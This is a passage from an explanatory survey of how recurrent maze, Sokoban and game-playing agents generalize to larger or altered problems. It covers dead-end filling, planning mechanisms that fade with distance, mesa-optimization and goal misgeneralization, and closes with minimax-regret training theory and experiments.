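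*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studied a related design, often called an implicit network. Given an input x, it solves for a state z that another iteration would leave unchanged, so that z = f(x, z). Success on harder problems correlated with *path independence*, meaning that the network reaches the same final state whatever state it starts from. On 13×13 mazes, a path-independent network solved every maze even when the researchers searched for starting states that would make it fail. The same attack reduced a path-dependent network's success rate from 87% to zero. Path independence means that the answer depends only on the maze, but it does not determine which function of the maze the network computes.

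Work on looped transformers, which also apply one block of layers repeatedly, supports the case for recall. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves that without recall, the states such a network can settle into cannot depend strongly on the input.

But reusing a block doesn't guarantee that a network will generalize to larger problems. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) reports on 64 looped transformers that all scored perfectly on inputs of the training lengths. On longer inputs, their scores ranged from 0 to 1, and from 0.10 to 0.95 among networks that differed only in their random seed. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that on binary addition, some runs stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while the accuracy of others collapsed soon after them. *Learning to Extrapolate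 in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that on graph connectivity, extra iterations may help only within a limited range.

A network can also lose an answer it has already computed. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained looped transformers to follow the steps of a small abstract machine and give the final result after 32 iterations. Their answers were always correct after 32 iterations, but only 22% were still correct after 64. Asking about a randomly chosen step during training, rather than always the last, raised this to 99.8%. These are capability failures, and better training can prevent them. The maze networks had a different problem, which tests that varied only maze size had not detected.

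### Changing more than the size

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best maze network from each of the two 2022 studies. They call Bansal and colleagues' network DT-Net and Anil and colleagues' network PI-Net. Both have about 780,000 parameters and were trained on the same 50,000 mazes of size 9×9.

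The training mazes contained no loops, so there was exactly one route from start to goal that didn't double back. The start was also always in a dead end, with a single open neighbour. Earlier tests used larger mazes but kept both features. Knutson and colleagues varied the mazes' size, start position and loops.

When only the maze size changed, the earlier results held up. The tests used 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every one. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but did worse above 59×59, and its results were identical after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations. Its weakness may come partly from a memory limit in the program that searches for the unchanging state. At what seems to have been the original limit, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze, and these tests used a limit 25 times as high.

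In the next test, the start could have several open neighbours, but the mazes still had no loops. Accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net. The share of failures stayed fairly stable as the mazes grew, but both networks did worse the more open neighbours the start had.

Finally, they added loops to loop-free mazes by opening each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with probability p, which they call *percolation*. Accuracy fell rapidly for both networks as p rose above zero. Running DT-Net beyond 30 iterations made no difference, so its drop in accuracy wasn't due to stopping too early.

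### Filling dead ends by hand

DT-Net's wrong answers left in the maze's loops, which is a clue to the rule it was following. *Dead-end filling*, a classic maze-solving procedure, makes the same mistake. It repeatedly fills in every cell that has only one unfilled neighbour, except the start and the goal, until no such cells remain.

Take a maze with nine cells, where lines mark open passages, A is the start and I is the goal:

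```
A   B---C
|   |
D---E---F
|       |
G---H   I
```

C and H are dead ends, so the procedure fills them first. That turns B and G into dead ends, and it fills those next. The cells that remain form the path A–D–E–F–I. Now open the wall between C and F, which creates the loop B–C–F–E:

```
A   B---C
|   |   |
D---E---F
|       |
G---H   I
```

| Round | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
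| 1 | fill C and H | fill H |
| 2 | fill B and G | fill G |
| 3 | nothing to fill | nothing to fill |
| Cells left | A, D, E, F, I | A, B, C, D, E, F, I |

The shortest path is the same in both mazes, but in the second the procedure also leaves B and C in place. Each cell on the loop has two neighbours on the loop, so none of them can be the first to become a dead end. Further rounds change nothing, just as extra iterations didn't help DT-Net.

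A loop causes an error even when it doesn't touch the path, because dead-end filling leaves both the loop and the side corridor leading to it unfilled. The procedure therefore gives the right answer exactly when the maze has no loops, whatever its size.

The Alignment Forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* shows this process in a network of Bansal and colleagues' design that a researcher trained in 2023. It presents the network's output over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze. The network seems to mark dead ends as off the path first and then extend these marks back along the corridors. The marks continue past a junction only after all but one of its branches have been marked. The post shows only one maze. It also explains why training would allow such a rule. If a maze has only one route, the network has to find a path but never has to compare the lengths of two. This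 work led to research on a network that plays Sokoban, which the next section discusses.

### How closely DT-Net follows the procedure

To test the resemblance, Knutson and colleagues wrote a program for dead-end filling and ran it on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. DT-Net's output matched the program's on 98.8% of them, including cases where both were wrong.

The matching errors are stronger evidence about the rule than the matching correct answers, since any correct solver would agree with dead-end filling on a loop-free maze. On mazes with loops, DT-Net almost always gave the same wrong answer as the program. A maze can have a great many wrong answers, so a network that was merely confused by loops would be unlikely to choose the same one.

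PI-Net's output often looked similar but was missing some segments of the path or the loops, so its exact agreement was low. Knutson and colleagues think the network may have learned a poorer approximation of the same procedure.

DT-Net failed on 28% of 9×9 mazes in which the start has several neighbours, which is evidence against a perfect match between the network and dead-end filling. Dead-end filling solves such mazes. In the loop-free example, moving the start from A to D makes A another dead end, and filling the dead ends leaves D, E, F and I, the correct path.

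DT-Net's mistakes were often in the start cell or next to it. In training, the start always had exactly one way out, so the network may have learned to handle it in a way that works only in that case. But this wouldn't obviously explain why some answers lacked large parts of the path, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the failures. They conclude that DT-Net has only approximately learned dead-end filling.

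Matching outputs also don't prove that the network works through the maze as the program does. Zhou and colleagues took a publicly released recurrent maze network, trained to avoid overthinking, and froze each pixel's internal state as soon as its answer appeared. Freezing would not affect dead-end filling, because a filled cell stays filled and a cell on the path never changes. But the network solved none of 32 mazes this way. When they froze each pixel four iterations later, it solved all 32. Evidently, a pixel's internal state still had to change after the right answer appeared there.

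How a network's iterations end also gives little evidence of the rule it follows. Bansal and colleagues had attributed their networks' success to convergence to a fixed point, a state that no longer changes. Knutson and colleagues examined DT-Net's states after 3,000 iterations and found that it usually alternated between two of them, in 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and 98 of 100 at 59×59, but still gave correct answers. PI-Net always settled into a single state but was less accurate on the largest mazes.

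### Training on mazes with loops

One possible remedy is to include loops in the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net and a simpler implicit network, IT-Net, from random weights. They kept the training mazes at 9×9 and varied p from 0 to 0.99.

Raising p from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. At p = 0.01, about 15% of 9×9 mazes contain a loop. The researchers think the loops may have led DT-Net to learn a different kind of algorithm that can handle them, but they couldn't identify it. Some improvement was to be expected anyway, because most of the test mazes had loops.

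However, as p increased further, the networks became worse at generalizing to larger mazes. The DT-Net trained without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Part of the decline may come from how the tests were built. At any p above zero, larger mazes also have more loops, so comparing maze sizes doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of loops.

Another possible reason is that the intended rule is harder to learn. Dead-end filling only checks how many open neighbours a cell has. A rule that finds shortest paths among loops has to compare routes, which get longer as the maze grows. If this is right, DT-Net did so well on large mazes partly because it had learned the wrong rule. The experiments don't test this directly.

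Teaching the network the steps of a better procedure may not solve the problem either. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* trained recurrent networks to imitate search strategies from computer science. The networks reproduced the strategies on test mazes, but they generalized less well than networks trained only on final answers, and their performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of connections.

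### A wrong rule or a wrong goal?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net's failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization. The suggestion has some merit, because the network can connect whatever start and goal it receives and adjusts when someone moves the goal. People associate that kind of flexibility with pursuing an end. The Alignment Forum post calls the procedure "technically a learned optimizer", though one with a very limited range of goals.

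To explain the errors, though, we need to say which wrong goal the network has. A natural candidate, "mark every cell that lies on some route from start to goal", fits DT-Net's results less well than dead-end filling does. The two give the same answer in the nine-cell maze with a loop, but differ when a side corridor ends in a loop. Dead-end filling would leave that loop, while a network with this goal would erase it, because no route from start to goal passes through it without doubling back. Opening walls at random creates many such loops, and DT-Net matched dead-end filling on nearly all the mazes. We could change the goal to "remove everything that is or becomes a dead end", but that only restates the dead-end filling procedure.

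Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the system be able to do the intended task, perhaps after a little tuning. The retraining experiment doesn't show this for the original DT-Net, because the new networks started from random weights. The evidence fits rule misgeneralization better. The cheese-seeking agents in a later section are a more natural example of a wrong goal, since they move through a maze competently but head for the wrong place.

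### When larger problems have new structure

The original tests used only loop-free mazes, from 9×9 to the largest size. This isolates the effect of size, but real problems often gain new structure as they grow. For example, a village map may show one road with a few lanes leading off it, while a city map is full of loops.

Knutson and colleagues' method of adding loops shows how quickly this can matter. A maze with g×g cells has 2g(g − 1) pairs of neighbouring cells. A loop-free maze connects g² − 1 of these pairs, which leaves (g − 1)² walls that could be opened. That makes 16 walls in a 9×9 maze and 2,401 in a 99×99 maze. If each opens with probability p, the chance that the maze has no loops is

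(1 − p)^((g − 1)²).

Since dead-end filling solves exactly the mazes without loops, this is also its expected accuracy:

| Maze size | Walls that could open | Accuracy at p = 0.001 | Accuracy at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| 29×29 | 196 | 82% | 14% |
| 59×59 | 841 | 43% | 0.02% |
| 99×99 | 2,401 | 9% | practically zero |

A tester who used small mazes with p = 0.001 would measure 98% accuracy and might dismiss the remaining errors as noise. On larger mazes, accuracy would fall steadily even though the solver applied the same rule just as reliably at every size. The decline would look like a gradual loss of ability. To find the cause, the tester would have to look at the wrong answers or compare mazes of the same size with and without loops.

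Newer networks do better on larger mazes, but their scores still don't show whether they follow the intended rule. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with only 10,000 parameters, in which each cell of the grid communicates just with its immediate neighbours. After training on the same kind of 9×9 mazes with one solution each, it solved all of the 201×201 test mazes, compared with 74% for DT-Net's design. The paper describes the network's method as a seemingly exact algorithm that explores many paths at once and then prunes the dead ends. A separate network was trained for 30×30 mazes with several possible routes, so the perfect score at 201×201 doesn't show what the first network would do in a maze with a loop.

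## What happens inside a learned planner when the board grows?

Researchers had to infer the maze network's rule from its outputs, but they have traced much of the computation inside a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. This let them identify the part of the plan that fails on a larger board and partly repair it.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard in the worst case as finding shortest plans in Blocksworld. The rule learners and graph networks from earlier sections did badly at it.

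*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network that does much better, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It learns by reinforcement learning alone and is not given the rules of the game or a search procedure. The most closely studied DRC comes from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). It has 1.29 million parameters and was trained for two billion moves on 10×10 boards, each with four boxes and an outer wall that leaves an 8×8 area for play. The reward was +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step.

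The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, 32 in each of its three layers. Each channel has one number for each square of the board. To update a square, the network combines the numbers there with those of the neighbouring squares, using small tables of weights, called kernels, that are the same for every square. It runs through the three layers three times before each move and carries the channels over to the next move. This version is called DRC(3,3), after its three layers and three repetitions.

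Experimenters can give the network extra *thinking steps* by showing it the same board several times before letting it move. The network hardly needs them on ordinary test levels, where it solves 99.3% without them. Six thinking steps raised the success rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels, which an earlier network had failed to solve, and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels.

Guez and colleagues had already argued from behaviour like this that the DRC learns an algorithm for approximate planning. When they tested it with up to seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version of the network. But they kept the board the same size, so the test gives little evidence about longer plans.

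### Plans stored on the board

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provided the first direct evidence of plans inside such a network. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and used *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether and in which direction the agent would later push a box off it. Another predicted the agent's own steps. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

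A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. When they wrote the long route into the network's activations, the agent took it in 90 to 99% of the walking levels and 56 to 81% of the pushing levels, depending on the layer they edited. Random edits of similar strength succeeded in at most 34% of levels.

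The agent also planned routes on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards where the experimenters had removed the agent itself. However, it needed more time to plan over longer distances. In one set of levels, a tempting first push blocks the entrance to a corridor with another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. We would expect this if plans spread across the board square by square.

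Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and labelled 59 of them *path channels*. A strong activation in a "box right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right. Twenty of the path channels are for boxes, ten are for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover the moves after that, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

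### How the network builds a plan

A plan begins as short fragments. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate the path channels in the squares next to those objects. Other kernels then extend the fragments. If "right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates "right" at the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates "right" at the next square to the left. Plans therefore grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Kernels for turns have smaller weights, so a plan usually goes straight until something blocks it.

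Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. These values stop a plan from running into a wall. The extension kernels also carry them back along the route, which erases it. On one 20×20 level, a plan growing backward from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned and hit a wall. The negative activation travelled back and weakened that branch, and the plan then grew along the other one. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

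They repeated this edit on a sample from 512 levels, wherever a plan had faded suddenly next to a negative value. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. A lower rate is expected in the short-term channels because negative values there have other uses too.

One of these uses is choosing between routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest switches the others off. The researchers call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. They tested it on a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. At first both routes were about equally active, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had switched off the other. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

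Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the network depends on the path channels by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute those channels from the current board.

| Channels erased | Fall in the success rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

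The middle row compares equal numbers of channels, because erasing more channels should do more damage whatever they contain. Losing path channels was still about four times as harmful. In another test, the researchers edited the box and agent channels to make the agent take a different move, and succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing only the agent's channels worked 53.2% of the time, since these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

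### Tests on larger boards

The kernels can run on a board of any size, but the network's output layer works only on 10×10 boards. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a few probes that read the next move from the last layer and pool the result over the whole board. The probes agreed with the original output layer on 77.9% of moves in medium levels, so they introduce some errors even at the training size.

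They tested the modified network on a public collection of human-made levels:

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10×10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One dimension above 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both dimensions above 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of those in training. But the table probably overstates the effect of size, because the larger levels are often harder in other ways. The network solved none of the 40 levels in the Nabokosmos set, though none is larger than 10×10. It also solved none of the 50 levels in the set named Sokoban, nearly all of which are large, but the researchers found such sets difficult themselves.

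Comparing levels from the same set removes some of this bias. The researchers' figures imply that the network solved 14 of the 19 larger levels in Sokoban Jr. 1 and 37 of the other 41. In Simple Sokoban, it solved 24 of the 51 larger levels and all ten of the others. Larger levels are still harder for the network, but the gap in Sokoban Jr. 1 is much smaller than in the overall table.

Extra thinking steps helped little. In most sets of levels, two to four extra steps helped somewhat, and adding more did not help. One level needed 128 extra steps. The network solved another with up to 16 but failed it with 32 or more, which resembles the overthinking seen in early maze networks.

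A simpler test used *zig-zag* levels, where the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. A person can see the route at once, and a larger board mainly makes it longer. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it got. On the larger boards, the agent pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

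### Plans that fade with distance

On a 40×40 board, Taufeeque and colleagues saw activations in the path channels weaken as a plan grew, until the plan could extend no further than 10 to 15 squares. Training had made the kernels only as strong as a 10×10 board requires.

A toy calculation shows how a small loss at each square can go unnoticed on small boards. Suppose a plan keeps 85% of its strength each time it grows by one square. The second and third columns of results show the effect of multiplying the weights, and with them this 85%, by 1.2 or 1.4.

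| Squares from the start | Original weights | Weights × 1.2 | Weights × 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 32 |
| 40 | 0.0015 | 2.2 | about 1,050 |

With the original weights, the plan is still visible after eight squares but has practically vanished after 40. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 roughly cancels this fading. Multiplying them by 1.4 makes any activation grow, whether or not it belongs to a good plan.

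The researchers tried this kind of repair, which they call weight steering, on the kernels that update the network's stored state. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved the level with the blocked branch at 40×40, while the original network could solve it at 20×20 but not at 30×30. On much larger boards, the plans faded again.

A factor of 1.4 did worse on that 40×40 level. The plan got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack, while activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step. According to the paper's main text, a factor of 1.4 solved a 40×40 level, but in the appendix, which describes the experiments in detail, 1.2 succeeded and 1.4 failed. The real network squeezes its activations into a fixed range, so they can't explode as in the toy calculation. Instead, strong and weak plans may end up with similar activations,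 which would prevent the pruning and selection mechanisms from distinguishing them.

This is a specific capability failure. Recurrence had removed the depth limit that stops graph networks from measuring long distances, but a plan must also stay strong enough to extend that far. The same kernels extend a plan in the same way at every size, so the network had not learned a rule that is wrong for long routes, whereas the maze network had learned one that is wrong for loops.

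Shah and colleagues count a network as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do it. The repair multiplied some weights by 1.2, which is very little tuning, so by that standard the original network was already capable of 25×25 zig-zags, even though it failed on them. The failure still wasn't goal misgeneralization, because an agent that gives up halfway through the lanes isn't competently pursuing another goal.

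### The plan that connects first

In training, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route earns more. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of this penalty in the path channels, where activations don't weaken in proportion to a route's total penalty. The network selects whichever plan connects a box to its target first, which is usually the shortest because plans grow one square at a time.

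To separate the two preferences, the researchers built a level with one box, one target and two routes between them, of lengths 13 and 7. They edited the network's starting state to contain both plans, with two squares missing from each. Both plans reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation because its last stretch was straight. The winner-takes-all mechanism then eliminated the shorter plan, and the network chose the longer path. When the longer plan had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the shorter plan won.

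The longer path takes six extra steps, which lower the score by 0.6 points. This is small compared with the 10 points for finishing a level, and the researchers call the difference benign. The box still reaches its target, so the network has kept the main part of the intended goal. It has replaced "take the shortest route" with a rule that nearly always gives the same result on training boards.

But the researchers changed the network's state as well as the board, so the experiment doesn't provide a distinguishing instance, which would be a level where the unedited network takes the longer path. Some larger levels might qualify, because they leave room for routes that differ in both length and number of turns. The network extends straight stretches more strongly than turns, so it might choose a long straight route over a shorter winding one, although nobody has reported testing this.

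A network that wastes steps may still be taking the penalty into account. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) noticed that the agent often paces in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. This lowers its reward, but the network's plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. New networks trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty did so in place of many of the circling steps. The pacing mostly gives the network time to plan, and losing a few tenths of a point is worthwhile if it prevents a mistake that would ruin the level.

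During training, a separate output predicts the total reward still to come. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network can estimate a plan's length but doesn't use the estimate to choose between plans.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Training is a form of optimization, since it searches for weights that earn more reward. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained system that itself optimizes for something when it runs, though they had no actual example at the time. The system's goal may differ from the one its designers used in training, so the idea is closely related to goal misgeneralization.

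Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the Sokoban network is one, citing its planning process and its path activations, which they see as a learned measure of value. Targets add positive activation to the routes that lead to them, obstacles add negative activation, and the network chooses the route with the strongest activation. On this reading, the experiment with the two paths shows that the network's learned values differ from the training reward.

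In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues were more sceptical, suggesting with low confidence that the network doesn't search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They also could not relate the number of thinking steps a level needs to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. Finally, they found no plans that were active at the same time and no mechanism for deciding between them.

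The 2025 study found both of these missing pieces. Two routes can be active together, and winner-takes-all connections choose between them. Whether an activation's strength counts as a predicted value is still in dispute. The strength depends on how soon a plan connects and how straight it is, and small biases in the weights break ties. Moving the agent one square or slightly altering an obstacle sometimes changes the choice even though the best plan stays the same.

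Bush and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on the result. In several levels, their agent dropped a route because it would have trapped a box or blocked a corridor. In others, it gave a box a new target because two boxes were heading for the same one. They also tested levels where they opened a shorter route by removing a wall after the agent had started. The agent sometimes switched to the shorter route and sometimes kept its old plan. They suggest that the network may treat some plans as complete and stop searching.

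These results are all consistent with a network that mainly checks whether a plan works and assesses how good it is only indirectly. Such a network optimizes in the sense that it builds and revises plans until they reach a particular end. If a mesa-optimizer must also compare plans by how well they serve its goal, the evidence that this network is one is much weaker. The looser sense is enough to make it meaningful to ask about the network's goals, because the researchers can identify the end state its plans are directed at and the mechanism that selects them. Dismantle-all, the one-line policy that takes every tower apart, has no such end state or selection mechanism.

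### Evidence from one architecture

One network is enough to show that training without any model of the game can produce an internal planner. Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels and extension kernels in four other DRC networks that started from different random weights, and most of the networks clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern, so the mechanism is not an accident of a single training run.

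The planning algorithm may still be a product of the architecture. A DRC has a number for every square in every channel and applies the same kernels across the board, so it can naturally represent a plan as a map and extend it step by step. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, an image-processing network without memory between moves. A probe could read future box movements from the ResNet almost as well as from the DRC, but the ResNet recomputed its plan at every move, and the plan didn't improve with time. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a ResNet too, and in a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man. Nobody has traced the weights of these networks in the same detail, and the researchers warn that a transformer might learn a different algorithm.

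The explanation is incomplete even for the DRC. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Larger levels often have more boxes and so require more of these switches. Fading plans explain the failures on zig-zags, but they may account for only some of the 420 unsolved levels with both dimensions above ten.

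## Do agents pursue the wrong goal when the number of objects changes?

On larger boards, the Sokoban network could no longer reach the intended goal. In another experiment, changing the number of each kind of object in a maze led a capable agent to pursue the wrong goal.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted a video game in which an agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Every training maze had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

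In the test, the agent made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally, it also went after keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while a chest stayed closed. An agent that pursued keys only to open chests would have had no reason to do this.

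A calculation shows why training gave so little reason to learn anything else. Suppose each opened chest earns one point and the next key or chest is always ten steps away. One agent alternates, fetching a key and then opening a chest. Another, the hoarder, collects all the keys first. With k keys and c chests, neither can open more than m = min(k, c) chests. The alternating agent needs 20m steps for this and the hoarder needs 10(k + m), so hoarding wastes

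10(k + m) − 20m = 10(k − m) steps.

This is zero whenever there are at least as many chests as keys, however large the maze is.

Hoarding also delays the first rewards, which slightly reduces their value because a reward at step s counts for only 0.999^(s − 1) points, the discount that Langosco and colleagues used. The table assumes that an episode ends after 128 steps, as in a later version of the game by Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

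| Keys and chests | Alternating agent opens chests at steps | Hoarder opens chests at steps | Reward lost by hoarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 6 chests | 20, 40, 60 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.0% |
| 6 keys, 12 chests | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 2.5% |
| 6 keys, 3 chests | 20, 40, 60 | 70, 80, 90 | 3.9% |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 20, 40, 60 | 110, 120 | 38% |

In the first two rows, both agents open the same number of chests and finish at the same step. Doubling the number of objects makes little difference as long as the ratio stays the same. In the third row, the hoarder wastes 30 steps, but the discount is so mild that it loses less than 4% of its reward. The loss becomes serious only in the last row, where the hoarder runs out of time before it reaches the third chest.

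The experiment therefore changed the ratio of keys to chests, not just the size of the maze. Even at a fixed ratio, the waste can grow with the maze. If there are always twice as many keys as chests, the hoarder wastes 10c steps in a maze with c chests. The ratio can also change because a problem gets bigger. If every house has four chests and one key in each room, hoarding wastes nothing in a house with up to four rooms but 160 steps in a house with twenty.

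### Cheese in the corner

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising because the corner was no longer a perfect guide.

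The discount may explain part of this. Each extra step reduces the reward by about 0.1%, so a mouse that visits the corner first and then walks ten steps to the cheese loses only about 1%. Rewards therefore differ only slightly between the two goals when the cheese is near the corner.

The region's size measures how varied the goal's position is, not how large the maze is. The mazes differed in size too, but the published results are grouped only by region, so they don't show whether the mouse missed the cheese more often in larger mazes.

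Seeking the corner can also be a temporary stage of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained in mazes with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. In the first phase, the agent moved up and left at random. In the second, it headed for the corner region and passed through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third phase. Stopping training in the second phase would have produced a corner-seeking agent, even though the cheese could be anywhere in most episodes.

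Varied training levels help only if they vary in the right feature. In CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs past obstacles to a coin, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to handle new obstacles, but it usually ran past coins placed elsewhere. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

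CoinRun also shows that an agent's learned goal can be hard to identify. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

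### Why ordinary training permits a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed a theory from these examples. It uses the earlier distinction between non-distinguishing and distinguishing instances, or *levels*. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses no true reward on non-distinguishing levels, but can lose more than an amount C on distinguishing ones.

Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in use are too. The total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize its average total reward over the training levels. Training is never perfect, so assume only that it finds a policy whose average is within ε of the highest possible.

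The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training may return a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in use but falls short of the best true reward by more than βC.

The proof constructs this policy, which pursues the proxy goal perfectly on every level. The policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, and more than C but at most one point on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within ε. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

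For example, suppose α is 1%, ε is 0.01, C is 0.5, and every level in use is distinguishing. The policy then comes within 0.01 of a perfect training score but loses more than half a point per level in use. This shows only that a wrong goal is possible. Whether training leads to one depends on which of the permitted policies the network and training method tend to produce.

### Minimizing the worst regret

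A different training objective removes the possibility, at least in theory. The *regret* of a policy on a level is the gap between the best achievable reward there and the reward the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Here π is the policy, θ is the level, V is expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses levels to maximize the policy's average regret, and the policy learns to minimize that maximum.

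In the tower example from the beginning, dismantle-all has no regret with one tower, but its regret can reach 0.34 with three. The adversary would therefore keep presenting instances with several towers until the policy stopped dismantling all of them.

The second theorem states that if training comes within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret, the policy is within ε of the best true reward on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. The share of distinguishing levels no longer matters. The proof takes two steps:

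1. The mixture of levels in use is one of the adversary's options, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its maximum regret.
2. A policy that sees the whole level can act optimally on each one, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. The trained policy's maximum regret is therefore at most ε.

The second step can fail if the policy can't see the whole level. Some regret is then unavoidable on the hardest mixture of levels, and training doesn't reward reducing regret on other mixtures below that amount. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by adding the difference to ε. Their extension covers any restricted set of policies, including those available to a network that can't represent a single policy that is optimal on both small and large instances. For such a network, the guarantee may be much weaker on small instances.

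An adversary that looked only for levels with low reward would not work, because it could choose unsolvable levels, which teach the agent nothing. When the researchers tried this, in most runs about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents did badly even on levels like those in ordinary training. With problems of different sizes, such an adversary would also tend to select large ones, because discounting lowers the reward for a long plan even if the plan is perfect. Regret avoids both problems by comparing each result with what was achievable on that level.

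### Results in three mazes

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three 13×13 maze environments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The ordinary method, *domain randomization*, drew new levels at random from a fixed mixture.

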